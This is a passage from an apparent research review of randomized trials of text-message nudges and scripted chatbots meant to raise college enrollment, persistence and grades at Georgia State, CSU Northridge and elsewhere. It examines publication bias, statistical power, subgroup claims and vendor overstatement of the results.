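National campaigns mostly sent everyone the same text, while the 2012 trial used each student's college plans. A later trial tested this kind of tailoring in 81 high schools served by GEAR UP, a federal program that prepares low-income students for college. About half of the 4,803 students got 37 texts with dates and tasks from their own college, and could reply to an advisor. Both groups kept the program's usual mentoring and aid counseling. The What Works Clearinghouse's *Study of College Transition Messaging in GEAR UP* (2026) reports that 71.9 percent of students enrolled within a year with the texts and 72.0 percent without them. Using the right college's name and dates is evidently not enough. Georgia State's reminders fit students more closely because they go out only when a task is unfinished, but none of the national trials tested that approach.

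The national campaigns may have added little because many students already had the information or help they needed. By 2016, students were hearing about college and financial aid from many organizations, and Castleman adds that texts had become so common that one more was easy to ignore. In the Common Application trial, most students were going to college anyway. Mathematica's *Study of College Transition Messaging in GEAR UP* suggests that GEAR UP's other support left less for texts to add. This explanation fits the state trial less well, because only about half of its control group was in college and the texts announced rules that had just changed.

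One explanation is that students faced an obstacle other than a lack of information. This has the best experimental support, though from a different trial, the tax-office experiment, in which help with the FAFSA raised enrollment and information alone did not. Castleman points out that software filled in part of the form from the family's tax return. A nudge leaves all of that work to the student. The low-income students in Texas who applied but did not enroll also seem to have met an obstacle that a reminder could not remove. Avery and colleagues suspect it was the advertised price of college.

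### Early results that were too good

The local gains may also have looked larger than they were. Suppose texts raise enrollment by 2 points, from 70 to 72 percent, and many researchers test them with 500 students in each group. In a trial of that size, a difference must be almost 6 points to be statistically significant. If journals mostly publish significant results, readers will mostly see trials in which chance roughly tripled the effect. A national campaign with a measured gain of 2 points will then appear to have failed at scale, even though it worked as well as the local ones.

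*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares a sample of nudge trials published in academic journals with all the trials run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that test nudges for governments. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the nudge unit trials. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70 percent of the difference, or around 5 points. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges themselves.

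Those trials covered many kinds of nudges, so the 70 percent figure can't be applied to college texting. Also, the 2012 trial was published even though the What Works Clearinghouse classes its overall gain as not significant. People remembered its best part. The College Board campaign shows how easily this can happen. For students who finished school in 2016, the brochures with extras produced a small but statistically significant rise in enrollment at a group of selective partner colleges, which the College Board could have reported as a success if it had stopped after that year. The gain was gone for the next year's students, and Gurantz and colleagues concluded that the first result was probably spurious.

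A larger trial of the original idea might help show whether the earlier results were inflated or the effect really faded. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Reducing Summer Melt* (2019) describes a $3.7 million trial planned for about 36,000 students in Alabama, Connecticut and Indiana, with a control group receiving its high schools' usual messages. The grant ended in June 2025, but the project page lists no results.

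### What an average of zero can hide

A zero average could combine a large gain for some students with an equally large loss for others, so Bird and colleagues estimated effects separately for the groups they could identify. For the roughly 176,000 first-generation students in the Common Application trial's enrollment data, the estimated effect was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about half a point by a rough calculation. For students with fee waivers, it was 0.2 points. The trial would have detected a gain or loss of even 2 points in either group. The result for first-generation students also weakens the case for generalizing from the 3.4-point gain at East Carolina to other automated outreach, though that chatbot came from the student's own college and could answer questions.

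This reassurance does not extend to groups that nobody examined. Suppose that 3 percent of the students were homeless or in foster care, and that the messages raised their enrollment by 10 points. If the messages had no effect on anyone else, average enrollment would rise by 0.3 points, which was the trial's estimate. A 10-point loss in the same group would be just as hard to see if everyone else gained 0.6 points, because the average gain would again be about 0.3 points.

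Analyzing one characteristic at a time can also hide effects. In Texas, an analysis by income alone would have shown a gain of about 1.5 points for students who were not low-income. That figure averages an 8.5-point gain among those with lower grades and an apparent 2.8-point loss among those with higher grades. But when researchers examine many combinations of characteristics, some will show large effects by chance, so a result like this one needs a second trial before anyone relies on it. The same caution applies to Kramer (2020), which tested differently worded text messages about college enrollment tasks. The wording made no difference on average, but messages that encouraged students to work with friends may have set back first-generation and Black students at some steps.

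The Common Application trial included only students who had registered to apply to college, and the College Board campaign covered only students who had taken its tests and scored in the top half. Both left out seniors who had done neither. The Texas trial, by contrast, counted every student enrolled in the participating schools, including those the texts never reached.

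## Chatbots for enrolled students at Georgia State and Northridge

College students face new deadlines. They have to renew the FAFSA every year, register for classes each semester, pay the bill, and clear any hold, which is a block a university office puts on a student's account until the student resolves a problem. Georgia State and Northridge extended their non-generative chatbots to enrolled students, hoping that more of them would stay and graduate. At both universities, the control group still received the usual emails and had access to staff, so these trials again tested a chatbot added to human help.

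### A trial and its repeat at Georgia State

*Conditions Under Which College Students Can Be Responsive to Text-Based Nudging* (Page, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials. The first covered 13,656 students at Georgia State's four-year Atlanta campus in 2018–19, and the second covered 11,561 students at Perimeter College, its two-year branch, in 2020–21. About a quarter of the students in each trial were first-generation. Roughly half of the Atlanta students and 57 percent of the Perimeter students received Pell Grants. Perimeter students had weaker high school grades, and their average age was nearly 24, so the second trial included some of the older students whom the summer chatbots had missed.

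The researchers used Atlanta to explore which tasks the chatbot could affect, then used Perimeter to check what they found. They pre-registered the Perimeter study, putting their plan on public record, after the texting had ended but before they analyzed the outcomes. That is later than usual, but it still limited their freedom to pick the results that looked best.

A student who was in the trial all year got 50 to 60 texts and sent back three or four. The table shows the results for the two tasks that nearly every student faces, adjusted for students' backgrounds. All the differences are statistically significant except the first FAFSA figure for Atlanta and the two in the bottom row.

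| Outcome | Atlanta control group | Difference (points) | Perimeter control group | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed the FAFSA by mid-March | 40.6% | +0.7 | 33.7% | +2.7 |
| Filed by mid-April | 55.3% | +3.3 | 38.3% | +3.3 |
| Filed by the end of the semester | 59.1% | +3.3 | 47.2% | +2.1 |
| Registered for fall by mid-April | 49.5% | +4.3 | 9.6% | +2.0 |
| Registered by late May | 63.1% | +2.9 | 23.4% | +2.9 |
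| Registered by mid- or late June | 65.9% | +2.5 | 28.4% | +2.4 |
| Graduated or still enrolled the next fall | 80.2% | +0.5 | 57.2% | +0.4 |

Before adjustment, the final FAFSA gains were 3.7 points at Atlanta and 1.5 at Perimeter. The paper's introduction reverses the two campuses. Part of Atlanta's registration gain came from students registering earlier, since the gain shrank as the control group caught up. Atlanta's FAFSA gain did not shrink, but the researchers stopped counting at the end of the spring semester, when students could still file.

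FAFSA reminders went only to students who had not filed, so the average effect across all students understates the effect on those who received them. Page and colleagues estimate an effect of 8.6 points on recipients at Perimeter by dividing the 2.1-point gain by the quarter of students who were sent a reminder. That is probably too high. The share they divide by fell from a third in March to a quarter in April, which would be impossible if it included everyone texted so far. It seems to leave out students who filed after an early reminder and so never got a later one. Dividing by a third gives about 6 points.

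### Urgent tasks and optional support

The chatbot had much larger effects on some tasks than on others, which Page and colleagues explain by how "acute" each task is. An unpaid bill is acute because the college drops students who don't pay by a certain date. Optional support, such as a review session for a hard course, may help a student more in the long run, but skipping it has no immediate consequence.

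| Subject of the text | Where | Outcome | Control group | Difference (points) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration hold | Atlanta, fall | Resolved the hold | 36.8% | +7.4 | Yes |
| Registration hold | Perimeter, fall | Saw an advisor | 54.1% | +6.6 | Yes |
| FAFSA verification | Perimeter, spring | Completed it | 22.4% | +8.2 | Yes |
| Unpaid bill | Atlanta, fall | Withdrawn for nonpayment | 20.6% | −10.3 | Yes |
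| Unpaid bill | Perimeter, spring | Withdrawn for nonpayment | 18.5% | −6.2 | Yes |
| Unpaid bill | Perimeter, fall | Withdrawn for nonpayment | 24.7% | +5.1 | No |
| General advice to see an advisor | Perimeter, spring | Saw an advisor | 46.6% | +1.2 | No |
| Review sessions | Atlanta, fall | Attended | 25.7% | −0.7 | No |
| Academic coaching | Perimeter, fall | Met a coach | 12.6% | +2.3 | No |
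| Career fair | Atlanta, fall | Attended | 3.3% | +1.0 | Yes |
| "Comeback Camp" for students with low grades | Perimeter, spring | Enrolled | 21.7% | +12.3 | Yes |

Meeting an advisor is the most useful comparison because it appears on both sides of this divide. Perimeter students whose text mentioned a hold on their account went to see an advisor more often, while a general suggestion to see one had little or no effect. Even this comparison is only suggestive, because the two estimates differ by about 5 points and the margin of error is about as large.

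The researchers did not randomize urgency, and they say the trials don't test their explanation. Urgent texts also went only to the students they concerned, so they were more relevant. Relevance alone doesn't seem to be enough, because the review-session texts went only to students in courses that offered such sessions, and attendance did not change. The urgency explanation fits Comeback Camp less well, because the camp was optional, yet its texts had one of the largest effects. The researchers suggest that students who had just seen poor fall grades could see what they stood to gain. The fall result for unpaid bills at Perimeter doesn't fit either, since withdrawals seem to have gone up, though with only 365 students this could be chance.

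Even the successful texts left most of these students' problems unresolved. Verification, which requires students to prove that the information on their FAFSA is correct, falls mainly on low-income students, who can lose their aid if they don't finish. With the chatbot, only about 31 percent of those selected completed it. Among Perimeter students with a registration hold in the fall, 79 percent of the control group and 73 percent of the chatbot group still had a hold at the end of the term. Brookings' *Best practices in nudging* gives one reason a reminder may fail, which is that it can help a student plan a bus trip to campus only if there is a bus. A reminder is similarly unlikely to help a student who can't pay a bill.

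Many of the texts that worked also sent the student to a person. When a student had several holds, the chatbot team texted the student about the one most likely to need a conversation with staff. A college that used the chatbot's results to justify fewer advisors would be removing part of what produced those results. Brookings says that nudges should never substitute for hiring more advisors.

### Why finished tasks did not keep more students in college

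Neither Georgia State trial found any effect on credits, grades or persistence (having graduated or still being enrolled the next fall). The estimated effect on persistence was about half a percentage point on each campus, with a margin of error of 1.4 points at Atlanta and 1.8 at Perimeter. Combining the two estimates gives a range from about −0.6 to 1.5 points.

The results for Perimeter students with unpaid bills help explain how a chatbot can help some students without changing overall retention much. In the spring, 1,984 students, about 17 percent of the sample, had a balance due. The texts reduced withdrawals for nonpayment among them by 6.2 percentage points, but the college reinstated many of the students it had dropped. When reinstated students are counted as enrolled, the gain was 3.0 points. That is about half a point across the whole sample, which a trial of this size can't distinguish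 from zero. The students who kept their classes may have benefited a great deal, and that matters to a college deciding whether to send such texts, but its overall retention rate probably won't rise much.

Mainstay, the company that sells the chatbot, has given a more favorable account. Its *Conditions under which college students can be responsive to nudging* quotes a Higher Ed Dive passage saying that a 3-point rise in FAFSA filing and registration, scaled to all Georgia State undergraduates, means more than 1,300 students moving ahead who "otherwise might have stopped out or been stuck in place." Most of those students would have come back anyway. Applying the trial's half-point estimate for persistence to the same number of undergraduates gives a little over 200 additional students who stayed enrolled, and the true figure could be zero.

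Page and colleagues report no separate effects for first-generation or Pell-eligible students, so the trials don't show who gained most. The trials also ended too soon to measure graduation for most of the sample. Georgia State's administrators thought the results were good enough to give the chatbot to everyone, and after that there was no control group.

### Four years with a control group at Northridge

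The Northridge trial included students who entered in 2018 and 2019. The university offered the CSUNny chatbot to 4,361 of them and withheld it from a control group of 4,347. Most were Pell-eligible and about half were first-generation, so disadvantaged students made up a large share of the sample. The university gave CSUNny to about 10,000 continuing students when the pandemic began in March 2020, and to every entering class from that fall, but continued to withhold it from the control group.

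The trial's most striking result comes from a single reminder that CSUNny texted on July 31, 2018, to new students who had not registered for fall classes. The analysis covers 621 unregistered students across the chatbot and control groups.

| Registered for fall classes | Control group | Chatbot group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| By August 16 | 31.5% | 65.7% | +34.2 points |
| By September 15, after a second text | 97.7% | 100% | +2.3 points |

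Nearly all of the 34-point effect therefore came from students acting earlier. The remaining 2.3 points amount to about eight students in the control group, judging from the published standard errors. Even those eight may have registered late rather than given up, because everyone in the main analysis was enrolled in the first semester. The reminder applied to only about one in seven new students. Averaged over the whole 2018 chatbot group, it added around 5 points to registration by mid-August, close to what Georgia State's chatbot added at Atlanta by mid-April.

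Registering early can itself help students with jobs or children, who have a better chance of getting classes at workable hours, and it can let the university process aid and plan staffing sooner. But neither university measured whether early registrants got better schedules, and at Northridge the chatbot group took no more credits in the first semester than the control group.

Mata and colleagues analyzed one other targeted campaign, about Early Start, a summer program for new students who need more preparation in math or writing. They report that the texts raised sign-ups by 11 points after the first reminder and 20 after the second. This result is less secure. The published standard errors imply that roughly 290 students got the texts and 970 did not, far from the even split that randomization would produce. Adjusting for students' backgrounds also cuts the estimates by about a fifth,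 which suggests that the groups differed to begin with.

### No detectable change by the fourth year

The long-run results, again adjusted for background, are close to zero throughout.

| Outcome | Control group | Difference with CSUNny | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled in second semester | 94.5% | +0.1 points | −0.9 to 1.1 |
| Enrolled in fourth semester | 78.4% | +0.2 points | −1.6 to 2.0 |
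| Enrolled in eighth semester | 67.6% | +0.4 points | −1.6 to 2.4 |
| Graduated by the end of year four | 19.0% | +0.5 points | −1.1 to 2.1 |
| Credits earned by eighth semester | 79.7 | −0.8 | −2.5 to 0.9 |
| Grade average by eighth semester | 2.30 | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.05 |

The trial could reliably detect effects on eighth-semester enrollment of about 2.3 percentage points or more. It would probably have detected an effect of one more student in 30 staying enrolled, but not one more in 100. Because software is cheap, the smaller effect might still be worth paying for.

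Mata and colleagues found no significant effect on enrollment or grades when they looked separately at first-generation, Pell-eligible, Hispanic and female students, but they don't publish these estimates. By a rough calculation, the margin of error for first-generation students would be about 2.8 points for eighth-semester enrollment. An effect as large as the 3.4-point enrollment gain at East Carolina would have had about a two-in-three chance of reaching significance, so the lack of a significant result is some evidence against a large benefit for this group, but not conclusive. The outcomes also differ, because East Carolina measured whether students arrived at all. Northridge began texting in the spring before students entered, partly to prevent summer melt, but the analysis includes only those who enrolled, so it can't show whether the texts helped prevent it.

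### Messages that reach the control group

A trial will understate a chatbot's effect if students pass its messages on to friends in the control group, which researchers call spillover. The Northridge trial did not measure this. By the fall of 2020, most students outside the control group were getting texts from CSUNny, so many people could have passed messages on.

*Examining the Relationship Between Randomization Strategies and Contamination in Higher Education Interventions* (Mata, Meyer and Page, 2026) provides the best available estimate of spillover, based on a survey of students in one section of a Georgia State chemistry course with its own chatbot. Nobody in the control group had asked for access. Thirty percent of respondents who had the chatbot said they had shared its messages or information from them. Among control group respondents, 10 percent knew the chatbot existed, and only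 one student reported getting anything from it through a classmate. The researchers used 10 to 30 percent as the plausible range for spillover. The 10 percent figure counts students who had heard of the chatbot, so the true figure could be lower, unless students received information without knowing its source.

If students who hear a message secondhand benefit as much as those who receive it, and 30 percent of the control group benefits this way, the measured difference between the groups is only 70 percent of the true effect. Dividing by 0.7 raises the Northridge estimate for eighth-semester enrollment from 0.4 to 0.6 points, and the top of its confidence interval from 2.4 to 3.4. Spillover would have to be far greater than 30 percent to hide a large effect. It is also unlikely to have affected the registration result much, since those texts went out in the summer before most of the students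 had met.

### How Northridge stopped targeting

In 2018–19, 30 of CSUNny's 82 campaigns (36 percent) were targeted. The share fell to 15 percent the next year and to 6 percent in 2022–23, when about four of 61 campaigns were targeted. More than half of the campaigns in 2022–23 gave general information such as calendar dates and campus resources.

Mata and colleagues give two reasons for the drop in targeting. General messages made sense in the pandemic, when every student needed the same news, and student records were scattered across offices, which made targeting hard to keep up year after year. The timing favors the second explanation. Most of the drop came in 2019–20, a year that was largely over when campuses closed, and targeting did not recover afterward. Targeting can also lead to mistakes. In January 2021, Georgia State's two-year campuses accidentally texted the wrong students to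 ask whether they planned to pay an overdue balance.

The same scattered records made the targeted messages hard to evaluate. A researcher can test a general message with only the original random assignment, but testing a FAFSA reminder also requires knowing which students in both the treatment and control groups had not filed on the day it went out, and which of them filed afterward. Northridge could not retrieve this information for most campaigns, so the effects of its FAFSA reminders are unknown. The 34-point result comes from one of only two targeted campaigns that researchers could analyze, both from the first year.

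For much of its four years, the Northridge trial tested something close to a broadcast service, so its null results don't rule out a benefit from four years of well-targeted reminders. Georgia State kept targeting its messages and saw no effect on persistence, but it tested each group of students for a year at most. The universities' messages also differed in tone. Georgia State typically told students what the problem was, what would happen if they ignored it, and what to do. Northridge's staff kept their messages upbeat and avoided any hint of bad consequences. That may have made the texts more pleasant and less urgent, but neither trial compared the two tones.

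### What a student's silence means

The opt-out rate for CSUNny's messages at Northridge never exceeded 4 percent in a year. Mata and colleagues take this as a sign that students were receptive and found the messages useful even when they did not answer. In *New Research from Brown University on Student Engagement*, a post on Mainstay's website, Fife (2025) goes further and tells colleges not to "over-interpret silence," arguing that staying subscribed is itself a form of engagement, though Mainstay has an obvious interest in that reading.

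Campaigns that invited a reply got one from about 5 percent of recipients on average, and the true average is lower because that figure leaves out campaigns nobody answered. But nearly 46 percent of recipients answered a check-in before the spring semester in 2019–20, and about 45 percent answered surveys asking whether they planned to return in the fall. Still, by 2022–23, only 3 percent of campaigns were designed to start a conversation.

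A low reply rate is a poor measure of whether a reminder works, because a student who gets a text about registration and then registers has no reason to write back. The 34-point effect shows that many students were reading the messages in the summer of 2018. In the chemistry course, over 90 percent of the surveyed students who had the chatbot said they read its messages. However, the survey was small and offered extra credit, and respondents had higher college grades than nonrespondents.

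A low opt-out rate is weak evidence that students were receptive to the texts, since ignoring a text takes less effort than stopping it. In April 2023, one message to admitted students mentioned that they could opt out, and a couple of hundred did, about 2 percent of recipients. Some had presumably stayed on the list only because they hadn't thought of leaving. The 2018 registration result also has no later equivalent, so the claim that students stayed receptive over the years rests only on opt-outs and replies.

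College staff cannot tell from a chatbot's records whether a student is doing fine or has stopped reading its messages. In the spring of 2021, the chatbot at Georgia State's two-year campuses texted students who had not registered for fall to ask why. About 20 percent replied. Of those, nearly half planned to register later, and 17 percent were not sure which classes to take. A few days later, the chatbot asked whether they needed help. About 12 percent answered, and half of those said yes. Together, the two questions raised registration by late May by 2.3 percentage points, from about 15 percent. They also gave staff the names of students who wanted help, but no information about the 88 percent who did not answer the second question.

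## The Georgia State course chatbot and the claim about first-generation students

In the fall of 2021, Georgia State used its chatbot in a course to text students about readings and exams instead of forms and bills. The following spring, the university and Mainstay announced that grades had gone up and that first-generation students had gained the most. Only about 125 first-generation students took part. When the researchers had data on nearly five times as many students overall, the average gain was half as large, and they found no evidence that first-generation students gained more than others.

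### What the chatbot added to the course

The first course was Introduction to American Government, which nearly all Georgia State students must take. In 2022–23, the researchers repeated the trial in Principles of Microeconomics. Both were large, fully online courses that many students had failed or withdrawn from. *Let's Chat* (Meyer, Page and colleagues, 2026) reports the combined results.

The researchers randomly chose half the students to receive two or three texts a week. A Monday text listed the week's work and often showed whether the student was behind. Other texts reminded students about an exam they had not taken, mentioned tutoring, or offered encouragement. In the government course, students could also ask for a practice quiz. The chatbot was non-generative and did not explain course material as a generative tutor would.

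A teaching assistant checked the chatbot's replies every day and answered questions that it could not. After a pilot semester, this usually took less than two hours a week. When one student wrote that the university had dropped them from the course for not paying tuition, the chatbot sent a link to the financial services office. The teaching assistant then added that the professor could give the student access to the online textbook in the meantime.

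The control group also got many reminders. Professors emailed everyone about due dates and wrote separately to students who missed an exam or stopped logging in. Students in both groups also got texts from Georgia State's campus-wide chatbot. The trial therefore measured the effect of adding a second chatbot, backed by a teaching assistant, to a course where students already get reminders.

### The 2022 announcement

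The first paper covered the 509 students who took government in the fall of 2021. In the control group, 60 percent earned an A or B, and the chatbot raised that share by 8 percentage points, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. Among first-generation students, it raised the share by 16 points, from 45 percent. The Fordham Institute, an education think tank, reported that first-generation students' final grades rose by about 11 points out of 100 and they spent over 90 more minutes on the textbook during the semester.

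This result was reasonable to expect because first-generation students are less likely to have a parent who can advise them about college. Michael Evans, who taught the course, told The Chronicle that many students who meet deadlines are not especially organized and "just have fewer concerns in their life," such as jobs and family duties.

The university and the company publicized the finding. Timothy Renick said in a news release, which eCampus News republished as *Chatbot boosts student performance at Georgia State*, that 11 points was "more than a full letter grade" and could decide whether a student kept a scholarship. Mainstay (2022) used the trial to launch a "virtual teaching assistant" for other colleges, quoting Renick on "the biggest gains enjoyed by first-generation students in the course." Two months earlier, the Stanford education professor Mitchell Stevens had told Inside Higher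 Ed (2022) that educational technology was a "promise-heavy and information-thin domain."

Mainstay's release also said students with the chatbot were 16 percent more likely to earn a B or higher. That does not match the published figures, since a rise of 8 points from 60 percent is a 13 percent increase. The 11-point gain may not mean that a typical student did a letter grade better. Later versions of the paper count a dropped course as a grade of zero. If the first version did too, a few more students finishing the course could account for much of the gain.

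### How the estimate changed

The researchers ran the government trial for two more semesters, bringing its total to 1,568 students, and added 915 students in microeconomics. They revised the paper as the data came in.

| Version | Students | Gain in share earning an A or B | First-generation students |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 509 in government | 8 points | Gained 16 points |
| September 2023 | 1,568 in government, 915 in microeconomics | 5 and 6 points | No detectable difference from others |
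| November 2024 | The same 2,483, combined | 4 points | No detectable difference from others |
| June 2026 | The same 2,483, combined | 4 points | No detectable difference from others |

The larger gain for first-generation students disappeared in *Let's Chat* (Meyer, Page and colleagues, 2023). Over all three semesters of the government course, the share earning an A or B rose by 4 points among both first-generation students and everyone else. That figure includes the fall of 2021, so the estimate for the two later semesters must have been close to zero, or about −2 points by a rough calculation. The researchers had predicted that first-generation students would gain more, but the prediction failed when they collected more data. A Mainstay page, *Boost academic performance with text messaging*, promotes the trial under the heading "Closing the achievement gap for first-generation students."

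The average gain is also less certain than it appears in the paper's abstract. In the 2026 version, the share of students earning an A or B rose by 4.4 percentage points from 61 percent (95 percent confidence interval about 0.9 to 7.9). But that share was not among the main outcomes the researchers had named in advance, which were the numeric final grade, the rate of failing or withdrawing, on-time work, and students' sense of support. The numeric grade rose by 1.8 points (interval −0.6 to 4.2) and the rate of failing or withdrawing fell by 2 percentage points, but chance could explain both changes. A survey in the government course found no change in students' sense of support, and the university could not supply data on whether work was on time.

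After Meyer and colleagues adjusted for having tested several grade outcomes at once, the p-value for earning an A or B was 0.09, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the chatbot had no effect. The chatbot probably raised grades a little, but this trial is not conclusive.

### Why a gain in one group does not show a difference

A significant effect in one group and not in another does not establish that the first group gained more, although it is commonly read that way. The results in the 2023 version show why this reading is wrong. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of students earning an A or B, with the margin of error (half the width of the 95 percent confidence interval) in brackets.

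| Group | Government | Microeconomics |
|---|---|---|
| First-generation | +4 (±9) | +13 (±13) |
| Not first-generation | +4 (±5) | +5 (±7) |
| Pell-eligible | +2 (±6) | +5 (±8) |
| Not Pell-eligible | +8 (±7) | +8 (±9) |
| Women | +2 (±6) | +12 (±8) |
| Men | +7 (±6) | +1 (±8) |

In government, the gain was significant for men and not for women, but this doesn't show that the chatbot helped men more. The two gains differ by 5 points, and the margin of error for that difference, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, is just under 9 points. Men may therefore have gained more than women, the same, or less. In microeconomics, the pattern was reversed.

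The same calculation casts doubt on the 2022 claim, even using only the data available then. If first-generation students were about a quarter of the class and gained 16 points while the whole class gained 8, the other students must have gained about 5. The margins of error were roughly 17 points for first-generation students and 10 for the others, before any adjustment for students' backgrounds. The difference between the two groups' gains was therefore about 11 points, with a margin of error of about 20. The trial provided almost no evidence that first-generation students gained more than other students, though the announcements reported a large gain for them.

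The full data do not show that the two groups gained equally, either. Across the courses combined, first-generation students gained about 7 points and others about 4. The gap of roughly 3 points has a margin of error of about 8, so first-generation students could benefit noticeably more than others or somewhat less. The East Carolina results are similarly uncertain because they came without a published test of the difference.

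### Forty-two tests

For the 2026 version, Meyer and colleagues tested the differences directly. They compared six pairs of groups, such as first-generation and other students, on seven grade outcomes each, for 42 tests in total. Of the five significant results, three involved Pell eligibility, two involved whether students were retaking the course, and none involved first-generation status.

Five differences in 42 tests is weaker evidence than it may sound. A test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of finding a difference where none exists, so 42 tests would produce about two false positives on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 88 percent, and the chance of five or more would be about 6 percent. The paper does not state which level the researchers used for these tests, and its tables also mark results at the 10 percent level,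 where chance alone would produce about four.

The tests were not independent, because a student who earns an A has also earned a B or higher. If Pell-eligible students in the chatbot group happened to have a bad semester for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, that could produce several false positives at once. Three significant results for Pell eligibility are therefore weaker evidence than three independent findings.

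They still deserve attention because they point the opposite way from the 2022 announcement. In both courses, the estimated gain in A and B grades was smaller for Pell-eligible students. In government, the chatbot raised the drop rate by 4 percentage points among Pell-eligible students and lowered it by 3 points among others, a difference reported in the 2023 version as significant at the 1 percent level. Dropping a course in the first two weeks carries no penalty, so this may not have hurt anyone. But the trial does not support the idea that a course chatbot narrows the gap between low-income students and their classmates, and the chatbot may have widened that gap slightly.

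### Women in microeconomics

The 2026 paper reports one exception to its finding that groups gained about equally. In microeconomics, women's final grades rose by 7 points with the chatbot, while men's did not change detectably. Women also became 11 percentage points more likely to earn an A or B and 6 percentage points less likely to drop the course. They completed more of the practice work, which fits the idea that the reminders helped.

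The direct tests of the difference give weaker evidence. The difference was significant at the usual 5 percent level for only one of the eight grade outcomes, the share earning a C or higher. The p-value was 0.07 for final grades and 0.06 for earning an A or B. The paper's introduction also states that women were 10 percentage points less likely to fail or withdraw, but the figure in its table is 4 points and is not significant. The larger figure seems to come from an earlier version that also counted dropped courses.

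Meyer and colleagues suggest that regular feedback may help women in economics because women often underestimate their performance in subjects that people associate with men. That could explain why government showed no such pattern. The difference between the courses may also be due to chance, since the average gain over both courses was about 5 points for both women and men. The result justifies repeating the trial in economics, but it is too early to expect the same gain elsewhere.

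### How many students a subgroup claim needs

Researchers can work out before a trial whether it will be large enough. For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of students needed in each arm (the chatbot group or the control group) is roughly

*n* = 15.7 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the rate without the program and *d* is the effect to detect. The 15.7 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect at the 5 percent level. To detect a 3-point rise from 80 percent, a college needs 15.7 × 0.16 / 0.0009, or about 2,800 students in each arm and 5,600 in all.

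Suppose the college also wants to know whether the effect differs by 3 points between two equally large groups. Each group has half the students, so the variance (the square of the standard error) of its estimated effect is twice that of the overall estimate. Subtracting one group's estimate from the other's adds their variances, so the variance of the difference is four times that of the overall estimate. The trial therefore needs four times as many students, about 22,000.

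If first-generation students make up only a quarter of the sample, the multiple rises from 4 to 5.3, which means a sample of about 30,000 students. Detecting a difference half as large would require four times as many.

The Georgia State trials were far smaller. The researchers had planned to detect an average effect of 0.157 standard deviations, or nearly 8 points in the share earning an A or B. By a rough calculation, the combined data could reliably detect a gap of about 12 points between first-generation and other students, while the first semester alone could reliably detect only a gap of about 28 points or more. As with small trials of text messages, a statistically significant difference in a sample that size is likely to be exaggerated.

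*ED Awards $7.6 Million Grant to Georgia State U and Partner Schools* (Lucariello, 2024) describes a federal grant for further tests of chatbots in first-year math and English courses at Georgia State, its two-year college, Morgan State University and the University of Central Florida. According to the National Institute for Student Success' *Chatbot Launch*, trials have begun in math and will run through 2027. The trials would need about 25,000 students in courses like these to detect an extra benefit for first-generation students as large as the average gain of 4 points.

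### Which grades moved

Georgia State chose these courses because so many students failed or withdrew. But the clearest gains were among students who were likely to pass anyway, and the chatbot seems mainly to have raised some C's to B's. Final grades rose significantly between the 35th and 75th percentiles of the class and at the 95th, with no detectable change at the bottom.

Meyer and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's effect varied across the grade range. This is plausible, but they again rely on comparing significant results with nonsignificant ones, and they report no direct test of the difference. The share of students earning a C or higher rose by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, with an interval from about −0.8 to 5.8, so the chatbot may have helped some struggling students too.

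It is not clear how the texts raised grades. Tutoring attendance was 5 percent without the chatbot and 2 percentage points higher with it, but that difference accounts for only about a tenth of the gain in A and B grades. In the government course, students with the chatbot showed no detectable increase in exams completed or time spent reading.

The gains did not carry over to other courses. Students' GPA in their other classes that semester changed by an estimated 0.02 points on a 4-point scale, and they were no more likely to take another course in the subject the next term. The texts evidently did not take much effort away from other classes, but students also did not develop lasting study habits that helped them elsewhere.

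### Students who replied

About half of the students in the chatbot group texted back at least once. Their final grades were 10.9 points higher than those of students who never replied, after Meyer and colleagues adjusted for background and high school grades. Each additional reply was associated with a grade 0.7 points higher. A vendor could easily present these correlations as proof that engaging with the chatbot raises grades.

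The trial's results show that replying cannot have caused most of this gap. If replying had raised grades by 10.9 points for half the group, and the texts had not harmed the other half, the group's average would have risen by about 5.5 points. It rose by 1.8, and the top of the confidence interval is only 4.2.

Self-selection probably explains part of the gap. The 2023 version notes that higher-achieving students were more likely to use the practice quizzes, which count as replies. Also, a student who drops the course in the second week has a grade of zero and few chances to reply, while one who stays until December has dozens. In that case, students reply more because they stay in the course, rather than staying because they reply.

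Researchers could test whether the conversation helps by randomly giving some students a chatbot they can write to and others the same texts without the ability to reply, but this trial did not. Students in the government course sent nearly five messages each on average, compared with about one in microeconomics, yet the estimated gains in A and B grades were similar. This suggests that most of the benefit came from the scheduled reminders, although the courses differed in other ways.

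The students' favorable reviews have a similar problem. In 2022, 92 percent of respondents recommended the chatbot, but only about 110 of the 255 students in the chatbot group reached that section of the survey. In the full government trial, 82 percent of respondents recommended keeping it. But Black students made up 40 percent of those who completed the survey and 55 percent of those who did not. Students retaking the course were also much less likely to respond, so the survey underrepresents those who had already struggled with it.

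### Students who had not agreed to texts

Like the university's earlier chatbot trials, this one included only students who had agreed to receive texts. In the pilot semester, 705 of the 828 students in the government course had agreed. The other 123, or 15 percent, got no messages. In the later trials, students like them were in neither the chatbot nor the control group, so the results don't include their grades.

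Some of these students may dislike texts from their university and do well without them, while others may have stopped dealing with official messages altogether. Georgia State could check its existing records to see how many of these students are first-generation or Pell-eligible and how often they fail the course. That would show whether the students the university cannot text are the ones most likely to need another kind of help, though not whether a chatbot would have helped them.

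## Trials of human advisors, in person and at a distance

The chatbot trials left the college's staff in place, so evidence on what students would lose without an advisor has to come from trials that offered one. Their results range from one of the largest gains in college degrees on record to no effect.

### Bottom Line's advisors

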